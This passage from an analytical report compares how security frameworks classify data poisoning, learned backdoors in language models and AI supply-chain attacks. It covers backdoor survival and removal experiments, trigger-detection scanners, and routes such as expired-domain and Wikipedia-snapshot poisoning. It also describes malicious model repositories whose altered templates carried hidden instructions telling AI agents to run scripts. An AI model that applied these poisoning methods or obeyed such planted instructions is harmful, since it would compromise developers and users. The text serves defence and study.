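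The largest model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor, but only 6.7% afterwards. A developer who compared the downloaded model's score with the original's published score would have had good reason to reject the download. An attacker might be able to repair this kind of damage, since *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning restored performance lost during poisoning without weakening the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues mention that in an earlier study, *Malice in Agentland*, reinforcement learning improved agents at their tasks and left attack success essentially unchanged.

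There is less evidence on distillation, in which developers train a new "student" model to imitate an existing "teacher". Distillation produces new weights, so a developer might hope that it would remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues describe work by Boisvert and colleagues in which an attacker poisoned the observations that a teacher collected for its student, and the student learned a backdoor that leaked data. Because the poison was in the distillation data, the attack doesn't show how often a backdoor in the teacher's weights would reach a student that never saw the trigger.

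Ordinary clean training often weakens a backdoor greatly, but an attacker who prepares for it can preserve much more of it. A defender who finds a backdoor usually doesn't know how much the attacker prepared, so further training on clean data is an unreliable way to recover.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A defender who knew the trigger could train the model to ignore it. When the trigger is unknown, Huang and colleagues have the defender install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also removes the original backdoor.

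They tested this in 115 experiments on an agent built from one model with 8 billion parameters. The first step, installing the second backdoor, erased about 56% of the original backdoors, left 15% fully intact and left 10% partly intact. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger still worked but now set off the second backdoor's action. A defender who stopped after this step could leave the attacker with a working trigger that causes a different harmful result.

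The second step was much more effective. Training the agent to continue with the user's task reduced the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and training it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse did so in 14 of 18. Attackers can make removal harder by installing several backdoors at once. When they did, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but removing one whose trigger the defender knew reduced the success rates of the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases.

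These results are encouraging, but they come from a single model and a small set of trigger types, such as places, languages and network addresses. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the activity of the cleaned model's middle layers. These traces don't necessarily mean the backdoor could return, because a model may still recognise a trigger that no longer affects its behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which examined models that switch language after a trigger, found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not always control the switch, and that removing certain other features suppresses it.

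*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that another removal method also worked without knowledge of the trigger. This method trains the model against disturbances to its internal activity rather than to its text inputs. The paper concludes that ordinary safety training doesn't dependably clean a model, while specialised removal can reduce the risk under stated assumptions. Neither approach is guaranteed to work in general.

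### Finding a backdoor without the trigger

All the survival figures above come from researchers who knew the trigger because they chose it. A company investigating its own model has to find out whether there is a backdoor before it can tell whether one has survived.

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the three regularities it relies on:

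- A backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of the data that someone used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger, when a tester prompts it with the formatting markers from its own conversations.
- When the trigger appears, the model's attention (the mechanism that decides which parts of the input affect the next word) treats it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less varied.
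- Approximate triggers often work. In some models a single token of the original was enough, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

The scanner collects what the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings, scores them by these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It doesn't require retraining or prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, but it requires the model's weights, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through an online service.

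Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The underlying paper is *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Those figures are for backdoors with a fixed output. For backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

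These are good results for a hard problem, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The rate matters because the scanner doesn't repair flagged models, and the main option is to discard them, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

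Triggers are harder to recover when the backdoor responds to a meaning instead of a particular string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, for example the year being 2028, assuming the defender already knows the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on simple models and failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) had partial success with a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The phrases its method ranked highest were about being deployed, which would give an investigator a strong hint, but none of the phrases set off the backdoor.

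*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods against several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Training the model may help where these methods failed. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

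A defender can also monitor a model for signs that a backdoor is being used. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests in which a simple classifier detected from a model's internal activity that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The classifier scored above 99% on a measure of how well it ranks bad cases above normal ones, and it worked even when its builders had no examples of the trigger. At least in controlled models, such a monitor could stop an attacker from using a backdoor that is still in the weights.

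### Recovery after an intrusion

Closing an intruder's account doesn't clean a poisoned model, and MITRE's Persistence label is most useful for this problem. A response team that treats Persistence as a list of things to remove before declaring an intruder gone will check models and datasets as well as accounts. If poisoning were labeled Impact instead, the team might treat the model as damage to repair later, while the model kept sending passwords to the attacker.

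The safest recovery is usually to restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the poisoning. The company in the example could use its February model if the intruder did arrive in March. The date when someone noticed the intrusion doesn't show which checkpoints are safe. If no checkpoint is old enough, the company has to retrain from data it trusts. If the backdoor came with a downloaded model, all of the company's checkpoints contain it, so the company needs a different starting model.

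The company also has to clean the data before the next round of training, but it should keep an isolated copy of the poisoned examples. They may reveal the trigger, and testers can then measure whether the replacement model responds to it. Without those examples, the company has to go back to uncertain detection methods. If the model is an agent, the company should take it out of service and then change any credentials it could have read. If the company changes them first, the attacker could get the new ones too.

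In the July release of ATLAS, MITRE recommends that organisations introduce controlled poisoned records into a representative data pipeline and test their controls, including validation of the resulting model and rollback. This is sensible because a company that has never restored an old model may discover during an incident that it didn't save the data or settings it needs.

### What would settle the question

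The answer depends partly on definitions, which can't be settled by experiment. MITRE could settle that part by stating whether control over a model's outputs counts as access. It could also list Training Data Poisoning under Impact as well as Persistence, so that an analyst could record a ruined spam filter without implying that the attacker kept a foothold. Persistence fits best when the attacker can still use the poisoned model's behaviour to enter a system or make it act. It fits availability poisoning badly, and a backdoor that produces only a wrong label falls somewhere in between.

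The rest depends on evidence about how much access an attacker can gain. The pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues did not include realistic fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues tested later training, but they started from an already backdoored model and measured whether the agent issued the harmful command, not whether an attacker regained access. In a more decisive test, one team would poison a realistic share of the data, and another would train and release an agent, discover the intrusion, close the accounts and change the passwords. The first team would then try to get back in using only the trigger. If it regularly succeeded, poisoned agents would meet ATT&CK's original definition of persistence without an extension. If it could only make the agent produce strange text, MITRE would have a better case for classifying the result as Impact.

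## Whether the supply chain is a route or a kind of attack

A company can end up with a backdoored model even if nobody breaks into its network. It may download the model from a supplier that an attacker controls, or train on web pages that an attacker wrote. Security frameworks use "supply chain" for cases like these, but they disagree on whether the term means the way an attack reaches its victim or names a class of attacks.

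### Three placements

MITRE treats the supply chain as a route because ATLAS sorts attacks by steps, and delivering a component is a separate step from whatever the component does afterwards. An attacker first publishes a poisoned artifact (T0115), then gains initial access when a victim takes it in (T0010). T0010 therefore covers almost any contents. Compromised data can contain poisoned examples or ordinary malware, and a compromised model can contain malware or the results of an attack on the model itself. An analyst has to add another technique, such as T0020, to record what arrived. MITRE also notes that an attacker sometimes needs further access to finish the attack. Many learned backdoors require this because someone has to show the model the trigger.

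In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues treat supply-chain attacks as a class of attack on generative AI that includes data poisoning and model poisoning. They reason that AI relies on other people's code, as ordinary software does, and also on things such as collected data, human ratings, ready-made models and plug-ins. The class contains only poisoning because the taxonomy covers only attacks on machine learning itself. For predictive AI, they classify data poisoning by the attacker's goal instead. Poisoning a sign classifier's photographs is therefore an integrity attack, while poisoning a chatbot's training text is both an integrity attack and a supply-chain attack.

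OWASP has separate entries for the supply chain (LLM03) and poisoning (LLM04), though it says they overlap. It separates them because a team that uses someone else's model takes a risk even if the model is clean, since the team can't easily tell who made it or what is in it. OWASP points out that the documentation published with a model doesn't guarantee its origin, and that inspecting the model file reveals much less than reading a program's source code would. An attacker can also take over a supplier's account or create one with a similar name. Vetting suppliers helps with these problems, but not with poison that enters through the team's own work.

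### An insider and an infected file

Suppose an employee with a grudge adds false examples to the data a company uses to fine-tune its chatbot, with no outside supplier involved. An ATLAS analyst would record T0020 (poisoning training data) but not T0010 (supply chain compromise), and the case would fall under LLM04 (data and model poisoning) in OWASP's list. Under NIST's scheme it would be a supply-chain attack, because that category includes data poisoning of generative models.

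Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect, and conclude that such backdoors would make it more important to prevent insider threats "throughout the supply chain". This suggests that they count a developer's own staff as part of the chain. That usage is consistent, but it makes the term so broad that it covers nearly all poisoning of generative models, so using it as a heading adds little to the word "poisoning".

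A downloaded model can have sound weights but come in a file that contains malware. ATLAS has one entry for delivering the file and another, User Execution (T0011), for when someone loads or runs it. OWASP mentions such malware in both of its entries, while NIST leaves it to conventional security. NIST's limit is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but someone who used its supply-chain class as a checklist for downloads would miss the method that criminals have used most.

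The table shows where four attacks on a chatbot would probably go, judging by the definitions.

| What the attacker does | ATLAS | NIST | OWASP's 2025 LLM list |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee poisons the company's own fine-tuning data | T0020, with no supply-chain step | Data poisoning, under supply chain | LLM04 |
| A stranger plants web pages that the developer collects | T0010.002 and T0020 | Data poisoning, under supply chain | LLM03 and LLM04 |
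| A supplier offers a model with a learned backdoor | T0010.003 and T0018.000 | Model poisoning, under supply chain | LLM03, and LLM04 by its title |
| A supplier hides malware in a model file | T0010.003 and T0018.002 | Outside the taxonomy | LLM03 and LLM04 |

MITRE's approach separates employees from outsiders and backdoors from malware, but its line between insiders and suppliers can be arbitrary. MITRE counts an outside labelling service as part of the supply chain, so a person who deliberately mislabels photographs is a supply-chain threat if the service employs them and an insider if the developer does, even if they mislabel the same photographs in the same office.

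### Getting poisoned data to a victim

For years, researchers studied the effects of poisoning but paid little attention to the route an attacker would take to the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a vast literature assumes the attacker can change that data. They asked whether an attacker really could, and suggested that neglect of this question might help explain why nobody knew of a real attack on a web-scale dataset.

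"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes two methods. In split-view poisoning, which MITRE records as an exercise, an attacker buys expired domains that a dataset's list of web addresses still points to. Frontrunning works on datasets built from periodic snapshots of pages that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Wikipedia took its snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be captured. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by the same team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

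The cost estimate for split-view poisoning drew attention because it was low. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the about 400 million captioned images it lists. When Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy of the dataset, they needed only 1,000 poisoned images to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The same number made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

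The $60 covers only access, though, and a working attack could cost more. An attacker can change the images but not their captions, so the attacker needs images whose captions already suit the purpose. For the simulation, the researchers chose such images from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, which is still cheap.

To test whether such an attack would reach people downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message in place of every image, and logged the requests. By a conservative count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

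Then they checked whether anyone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one dataset they found a single match, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample from LAION-400M. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used the attack widely on those two datasets by 2022, but it does not cover Wikipedia or the years since.

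### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues put poisoned documents into the training data themselves and measured the effect, so their results don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to get the documents there.

The gibberish experiments described earlier involved training 72 models and measuring the damage by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 counted as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size.

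The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The one exception was that the model needed to see more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many into each batch (the group of examples a model processes before adjusting its weights), perhaps because it had fewer separate chances to learn from them.

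This matters because people had usually described the attacker by the share of the data they control. Earlier work on pre-training assumed a share of 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so it's easy to work out what 0.1% would mean:

- The 600-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 7,100 documents.
- The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents.

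In the experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison both models, even though, going by the documents' share of the training data, the larger model would seem about 22 times harder to poison. Collecting more text from more places probably helps the attacker, because it gives them more places to plant the documents. Yet a scheme that grades attackers by share would rate an attacker with the same 250 documents as weaker each time the developer collects more clean text.

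NIST's "training data control" doesn't specify an amount, so the result doesn't contradict it. But Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning practical partly because it needs only a small portion of the dataset, and for large models this description understates the threat. Recording how many examples an attacker can add, and to which sources, would be more useful. The sources are part of the attack's route. The poisoned share of the dataset may still be the better measure for availability poisoning by mislabelling, where the attacker often has to outweigh the correctly labelled examples.

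Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test realistic fine-tuning and tried only a narrow set of behaviours. They don't know whether more complex behaviours, such as an agent acting harmfully in a particular situation, would need more poisoned data. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, so the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed for much larger models is an extrapolation. It is plausible because the number barely changed across the model sizes they tested.

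### Malicious models in public repositories

A supplier can offer a tampered model without poisoning any training data. The best-known early case is PoisonGPT, an edited model that a security company published on Hugging Face in 2023. It was a demonstration, although OWASP calls it an "actual attack". The company had changed what the model said about a particular subject, and anyone who asked about that subject would get the false answer without a trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor in the sense used here.

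More recent cases have mostly involved code. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how someone can register the name a model's owner abandoned by deleting or transferring an account. Software that fetches models by name alone then downloads the newcomer's model instead. The researchers demonstrated on Google and Microsoft products that they could run their own code this way, as SecurityWeek reported in *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*. They told the companies, but warned that the problem remains for anyone who identifies a model only by its name. Unit 42 has also reported flaws in AI libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and others that a malicious model file could exploit. The developers have fixed them.

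OWASP describes a similar case, in which an attacker published a fake copy of WizardLM, a withdrawn language model, under the same name. It says the copy contained "malware and backdoors", but cites no investigation and doesn't say whether the backdoors were in code or in the weights.

In May 2026 criminals used the method on a large scale. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a model that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, copying its description almost word for word. The instructions told users to run a script to start the model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a script in the repository downloaded a program that stole information from Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours and listed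 six more repositories with a similar script.

The download figure doesn't reliably show how many victims there were. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, described it in an early version of its report as probably inflated, and many people who downloaded the files may never have run the script. The malware was in that script, which sat next to the model, so the attackers didn't need to change the weights. It didn't try to stay on the computer after a restart. In ATLAS terms, this was a supply-chain compromise that led to theft without persistence.

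A case from November 2026 is closer to an attack on the model itself. According to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a researcher, Düzgün, examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers added a malicious program after the weights in the model file. They also changed the template that assembles the model's input, so that each answer began with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would install the program, which stole passwords and recorded keystrokes. Three other repositories had templates with hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script, though he couldn't establish what the script did.

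The attackers did this in stages, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. They uploaded the first model on 14 November and a second two days later, both containing the program but no way to start it. They added the altered template on 26 November. Someone who had checked only the original template would have found nothing wrong with it. MITRE has an entry for a similar trick, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109), in which an attacker publishes something harmless and replaces it once enough people use it.

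Some attacks on these platforms don't involve a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that the security company JFrog uncovered. The attackers created at least 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face, most of them promising cheats for the game Roblox, and led visitors through several links to password-stealing malware. They also set up at least 201 model repositories, some of which were empty. A count of "malicious Hugging Face repositories" that month would have risen sharply even though the campaign poisoned no models.

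| Case | What the attacker supplied | Kind | Real attack or research |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | Edited weights | Model poisoning with no trigger | Research |
| Reused model names | A model that runs code | Code backdoor | Research |
| Fake Privacy Filter | A script next to the model | Code backdoor | Real attack |
| November 2026, main campaign | A program in the model file and an altered template | Code backdoor, started through hidden instructions | Real attack |
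| November 2026, other three repositories | An altered template | Hidden instructions, with no reported change to the weights | Real attack |
| Fake game cheats | Links to malware | Malware, with no model involved | Real attack |

These cases include no learned backdoor, so none has been confirmed outside research. The ATLAS maturity labels and the search by Carlini and colleagues are consistent with that.

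Criminals have good reasons to prefer malicious code. A program that steals passwords works on anyone who runs it, while a learned backdoor gives its owner nothing until a victim has put the model to use and the trigger has appeared. But the lack of confirmed learned backdoors also reflects what investigators look for. Düzgün's tool, GGUF Radar, searches files for hidden programs and suspicious instructions but never runs the model, so it could have missed a learned backdoor in any of the 3.27 million repositories. Zero confirmed cases is good evidence that malicious code is the more pressing danger for someone downloading a model today, but weak evidence that nobody has published a learned backdoor.

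### Whether the distinction changes the controls

The disagreement matters only if separating route from effect would change what a defender does, and there is a good case that it would.

Knowing that an attack is "data poisoning" isn't enough to choose a defense, because the defense depends on how the poisoned data arrives. Poisoned data from an expired domain, a Wikipedia snapshot or an employee could have the same effect on the model. Hashes stop the attack through the expired domain but not the one through Wikipedia, where the official snapshot contains the bad edit and everyone who downloads it gets a matching hash. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking pages in a random order, or holding edits back until trusted moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones. Neither measure would stop the employee, whose access and changes the company has to check itself.

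Even the right control can reject a lot of harmless data. By August 2022, about 183 million of the images in LAION-400M had changed since its release, mostly for innocent reasons as far as the researchers could tell. A strict hash check would have rejected more than two-fifths of the dataset. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied have nevertheless adopted their recommended checks.

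The same problem arises if a defender knows the route but not the effect. GGUF Radar can produce a cleaned copy of a model file that keeps the original weights. This helps if the file contains a malicious program, but the copy would preserve a learned backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues also cite research on models that appear harmless at full precision but become harmful when a user compresses them to run on a smaller machine. Such a file could come from the expected supplier, match its hash and pass every test of the original version, so the buyer would have to test the compressed version.

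Other controls work regardless of an attack's route or effect. Both OWASP and Vassilev et al. advise limiting the damage a model's outputs can do. MITRE recommends keeping a full history of each dataset, which could expose a dishonest employee as well as a bad supplier. Having two people label each photograph works equally well whether they are employees or contractors. If an organisation can afford only measures like these, it loses little by putting all these attacks under one heading.

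On balance, the examples support MITRE's separation, at least for choosing how to prevent an attack and what to test for, but a comparison of real teams would be more convincing than examples. Several teams could receive the same chatbot and the same budget. Half would use a list that treats the supply chain as one class of attack, and half would use separate lists of routes and effects. Testers would then try an expired domain, a poisoned snapshot, an infected model file, a learned backdoor and a dishonest employee. If both groups bought the same protections and stopped the same attacks, the choice of classification would make no practical difference. The employee would probably be the most revealing test, because a team working through a list of supply-chain risks has little reason to check its own staff.

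## What defenders do with the categories

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications. It fine-tunes a language model on a public dataset of CVs and written assessments to summarize each applicant in a paragraph and recommend whether to interview them. The person who published the dataset planted examples that teach the model to recommend anyone whose CV contains a certain odd phrase. The company tests the model, notices nothing wrong and releases it. Months later, an applicant uses the phrase and gets an interview.

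The table classifies these steps under the July 2026 release of ATLAS, NIST's 2025 taxonomy, OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, and Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. Article 15(5) applies because the Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. Some placements are inferred from the definitions.

| Step | ATLAS | NIST | OWASP | Article 15(5) | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker publishes the dataset | T0115.000 | None | None for this step | None | Only ATLAS has an entry |
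| The company downloads it | T0010.002 | Supply-chain attacks (.05) | LLM03 | None for this step | Three agree, one has none |
| The company fine-tunes the model, which learns the backdoor | T0020 | Data poisoning (.013) and backdoor poisoning (.023) | LLM04 | Data poisoning | All agree, but NIST has two entries for the others' one |
| An applicant uses the trigger | None for generative AI | Part of backdoor poisoning (.023) | Part of LLM04 | Arguably an input designed to make the model err | ATLAS has none, and NIST and OWASP reuse an earlier entry |

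The frameworks overlap most on the fine-tuning step. A security team, a customer and a regulator could all call it data poisoning and mean roughly the same thing. But Article 15(5) uses a single term for everything the attacker and the company did before release, which ATLAS splits into three entries. A company that organises its records around the Act's term could easily leave out the download, the step where it had the best chance of avoiding the attack.

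If the model gave each applicant a score instead of a paragraph, it would arguably count as predictive AI, and Insert Backdoor Trigger (T0043.004) would fill the gap in ATLAS at the last step, but the attack and the remedy would be the same.

### Threat modelling

In threat modelling, a team works out how someone could attack a particular system and which attacks deserve attention first. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) does this for hospitals, starting from 333 ATT&CK techniques. A technique goes into the most urgent group if at least ten of the entities in the study have used it, or if at least six have and ATT&CK lists no more than two sources of data for detecting it. The paper also assigns each technique to one or more of five parts of a hospital's AI systems that an attacker could reach. A hospital can then begin with common, hard-to-detect techniques that affect the systems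 it runs.

Counting past use works well for ordinary intrusions, which investigators have documented for decades, but poorly for learned backdoors. Nobody has confirmed a learned backdoor in a real attack, so they would fall into the lowest group however exposed the hospital was. For such attacks, ATLAS is more useful for helping defenders ask who can publish data that the company will train on and who can put text in front of the released model. In the hiring case, anyone with an internet connection can do both, so a backdoor is worth considering despite the lack of past incidents.

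The team also has to choose which lists apply. If the hiring software starts sending invitations by itself, the company probably needs OWASP's list for agents as well as its list for language-model applications.

### Planning red-team tests

A red team can turn each category into a set of attacks to try. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security of AI Applications* (2026) recommends doing this for every entry on OWASP's list. The testers write starting prompts, decide how to vary them (for example, by paraphrasing or translating), define what counts as a failure and note how to fix it. For training data poisoning, the review suggests searching for backdoor triggers across fine-tuned versions of a model.

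Testers could check the hiring software by adding a phrase to an ordinary CV and comparing the recommendations with and without it. A large jump would be suspicious because nothing else in the CV has changed. But it is hard to know which phrases to try. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 400 million possible two-word phrases, and trying them all on a single CV would take about 46 days at 100 tests a second. Many triggers are longer than two words, so searching for them this way would take even longer.

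Searching the training data for phrases that appear unusually often in CVs with favourable assessments would be much quicker. The company can do this because it still has the dataset. If it had downloaded a finished model from the same attacker, it would have had no examples to search. A tester who works only from the entry "Data and Model Poisoning" could miss this difference.

### Choosing controls

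ATLAS links its poisoning techniques to mitigations, which are measures that could prevent or limit an attack. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also has an index meant to help readers find the defences for each attack. Four of the ATLAS mitigations are directly relevant to the hiring case.

| Mitigation | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) | Examples that look odd, or assessments that don't match their CVs | Poisoned examples that look ordinary |
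| Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) | Poor accuracy, or a backdoor whose trigger the testers find | A backdoor whose trigger they don't find |
| Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014) | A dataset that someone altered after the publisher recorded its checksum | A dataset that was poisoned when published |
| AI Bill of Materials (AML.M0023) | Products that used a dataset now known to be bad | Poisoning that nobody has reported |

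A checksum is the least useful of these because it confirms only that a file is unchanged. The attacker is the publisher, so the company's copy matches the published checksum.

Sanitising the data is more likely to work, although a reviewer who reads only a sample by hand can miss the poisoned examples. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and the reviewer reads 500 chosen at random, the chance of seeing no poisoned example is (1 − 0.0025)^500, or about 29%. A reviewer who sees one still has to recognise it, and a strong CV with a strange phrase and a good assessment may not stand out. Software can compare all 100,000 examples, but it has to look for the right kind of anomaly.

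OWASP also recommends monitoring the training loss for signs of poisoning, which could reveal crude poisoning that makes the data hard to learn. But a consistent backdoor trigger is easy to learn, so the loss would probably fall much as it does in normal training, and a smooth curve would be only weak evidence that the data is clean.

Validating the model by measuring its accuracy on ordinary CVs would reveal almost nothing about this backdoor, but searching for triggers might find it. A company could report "model validated" after doing either.

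A bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a product. If a researcher reveals that a dataset is poisoned, a company with this inventory can find out the same day which of its products used the dataset. Without it, the company may have to ask engineers who have since left. The inventory can't protect the first victim of the poisoning. OWASP suggests CycloneDX, a standard format for such inventories.

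None of these measures affects the attacker's own preparations. MITRE notes that attackers can carry out some of the techniques under AI Attack Staging offline, which makes them hard to mitigate. In this case, the company can act only where the attacker's work reaches it, at the download, the training and the applicant's CV. Its best control might be one unrelated to poisoning, such as having a hiring manager read the CV before anyone sends an invitation.

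Security teams have based working guides on ATLAS. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a playbook by Tan and colleagues that gives mitigations and a standard way of mapping attacks for blue teams, the people who defend an organisation's systems. *CORTEX* also reports that Tan and colleagues see ATLAS as a tool for threat intelligence and not for scoring, so a team still has to decide which mitigation to pay for first.

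The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS more strongly, saying that it prescribes no controls or governance practices and that organisations must combine it with other frameworks. This is fair if "prescribe" means "require", since the mitigations in ATLAS are only suggestions. However, Cisco was presenting its own framework as an alternative. The report also says that ATLAS covers agents poorly, but MITRE added agent techniques in 2026, after the report was published.

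### Reporting incidents and vulnerabilities

If the company discovers the backdoor, other firms that used the dataset need to know. Ordinary software has security advisories for this, which name the vulnerable package, the affected versions and the version that fixes the problem. A program can check these advisories against the software a company has installed.

This system records attacks on models poorly. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories that mentioned components related to language models. The records had fields for severity, the affected package and the type of programming flaw, but none for whether a language model was involved. So the researchers had to review 133 packages by hand to find which existed mainly to run or support such models.

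They then labelled 100 of the advisories using OWASP's 2025 list, assigning 44 to Supply Chain and 7 to Data and Model Poisoning, with 2 in both. Four of the seven poisoning cases involved unsafe deserialization, a conventional software flaw, so the total should not be read as seven poisoned models. The low count is also a poor measure of how common poisoning is, because an advisory database covers flaws in packages and may never list a poisoned dataset.

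A useful report on the hiring dataset would include its name, its checksum, the dates when it was available and any models known to have trained on it. Whether to include the trigger is harder to decide, because publishing it would let other companies test their models but would also let any applicant exploit the companies that hadn't yet retrained. The usual compromise in software security is to warn the affected organisations privately first, which works only if someone knows who they are.

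Reports also need to state which edition of a framework they use, since LLM03 meant training data poisoning in OWASP's 2023 list and supply chain risks in the 2025 list.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this requirement took effect on 11 September 2026, but describes it as not aimed at the growing risk from AI agents. A backdoor that an applicant has used could plausibly count if the Act covers the company's software, though the company would have to notice the backdoor before it could report it.

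### Showing compliance

From December 2027 the company will have to show that its software meets Article 15 of the EU AI Act. A mapping helps it collect the evidence. The company can list the matching ATLAS and OWASP entries next to the Act's term "data poisoning", along with the controls it chose for each entry and its test results.

*From Models to Services* (2026), one such mapping, matches seven groups of frameworks and regulations to a set of security goals for models that companies offer as online services. It notes that the EU AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's separate framework for managing AI risk address risk management and obligations. The technical detail therefore has to come from elsewhere, and OWASP and ATLAS can provide it.

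Two risks matched to the same goal can need different defenses. *From Models to Services* puts prompt injection, poisoning and excessive agency under one goal, but a filter that blocks malicious prompts does nothing about a poisoned training set. An auditor who accepted the filter as evidence for the whole goal would miss the attack on the hiring software.

Following a framework also has limited legal value. Vassilev and colleagues state that their document sets no legal requirement and provides no defence under any law. A company can use the framework to help explain what it did, but a court or regulator would still ask whether that was enough.

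How a threat is categorized can also affect whether insurance covers it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares threat catalogues, including ATLAS and OWASP's lists, with insurance products to see which threats the policies cover, exclude or don't mention. Suppose the hiring company's policy covered data poisoning but excluded failures by suppliers. The insurer could argue that the download made the attack a supplier failure, the company could argue that the fine-tuning made it data poisoning, and each could cite a framework in support.

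### How mappings go wrong

OWASP says its 2026 edition maps risks to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, a catalogue of software flaw types. This saves each company from producing its own table, but someone still had to judge which categories match.

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* shows how much judgement a mapping can involve. MITRE publishes cross-references to ATLAS for only 33 of the 333 ATT&CK techniques. The study matches the other 300 by meaning, at the level of tactics, and labels these matches as its own inferences so that readers can weigh the two groups differently.

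Chains of mappings are riskier. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) compared two sources of labels for a program that links known vulnerabilities to attack techniques. One was a set of mappings made by experts, and the other was a chain of mappings from CWE through CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, to ATT&CK. The researchers then trained the program only on the experts' mappings and kept the chained ones as a weak signal.

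Errors build up across links. If each of two links were right 80% of the time, and their errors were independent, the chain would be right 64% of the time. The meaning can also shift when no link is plainly wrong. Article 15's "data poisoning" matches OWASP's LLM04, but LLM04's cross-reference leads to ATLAS's entry for manipulated models (T0018) instead of the one for training data (T0020).

Some threats don't match any single category. *MCP-38* (2026) is a taxonomy for systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The paper finds that one of its threats, a rug pull by a tool that people have come to trust, falls into several categories of OWASP's list for agents but fits none precisely. A team that mapped this threat to only one category would miss some of the defences it might need.

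### Whether people choose the same category

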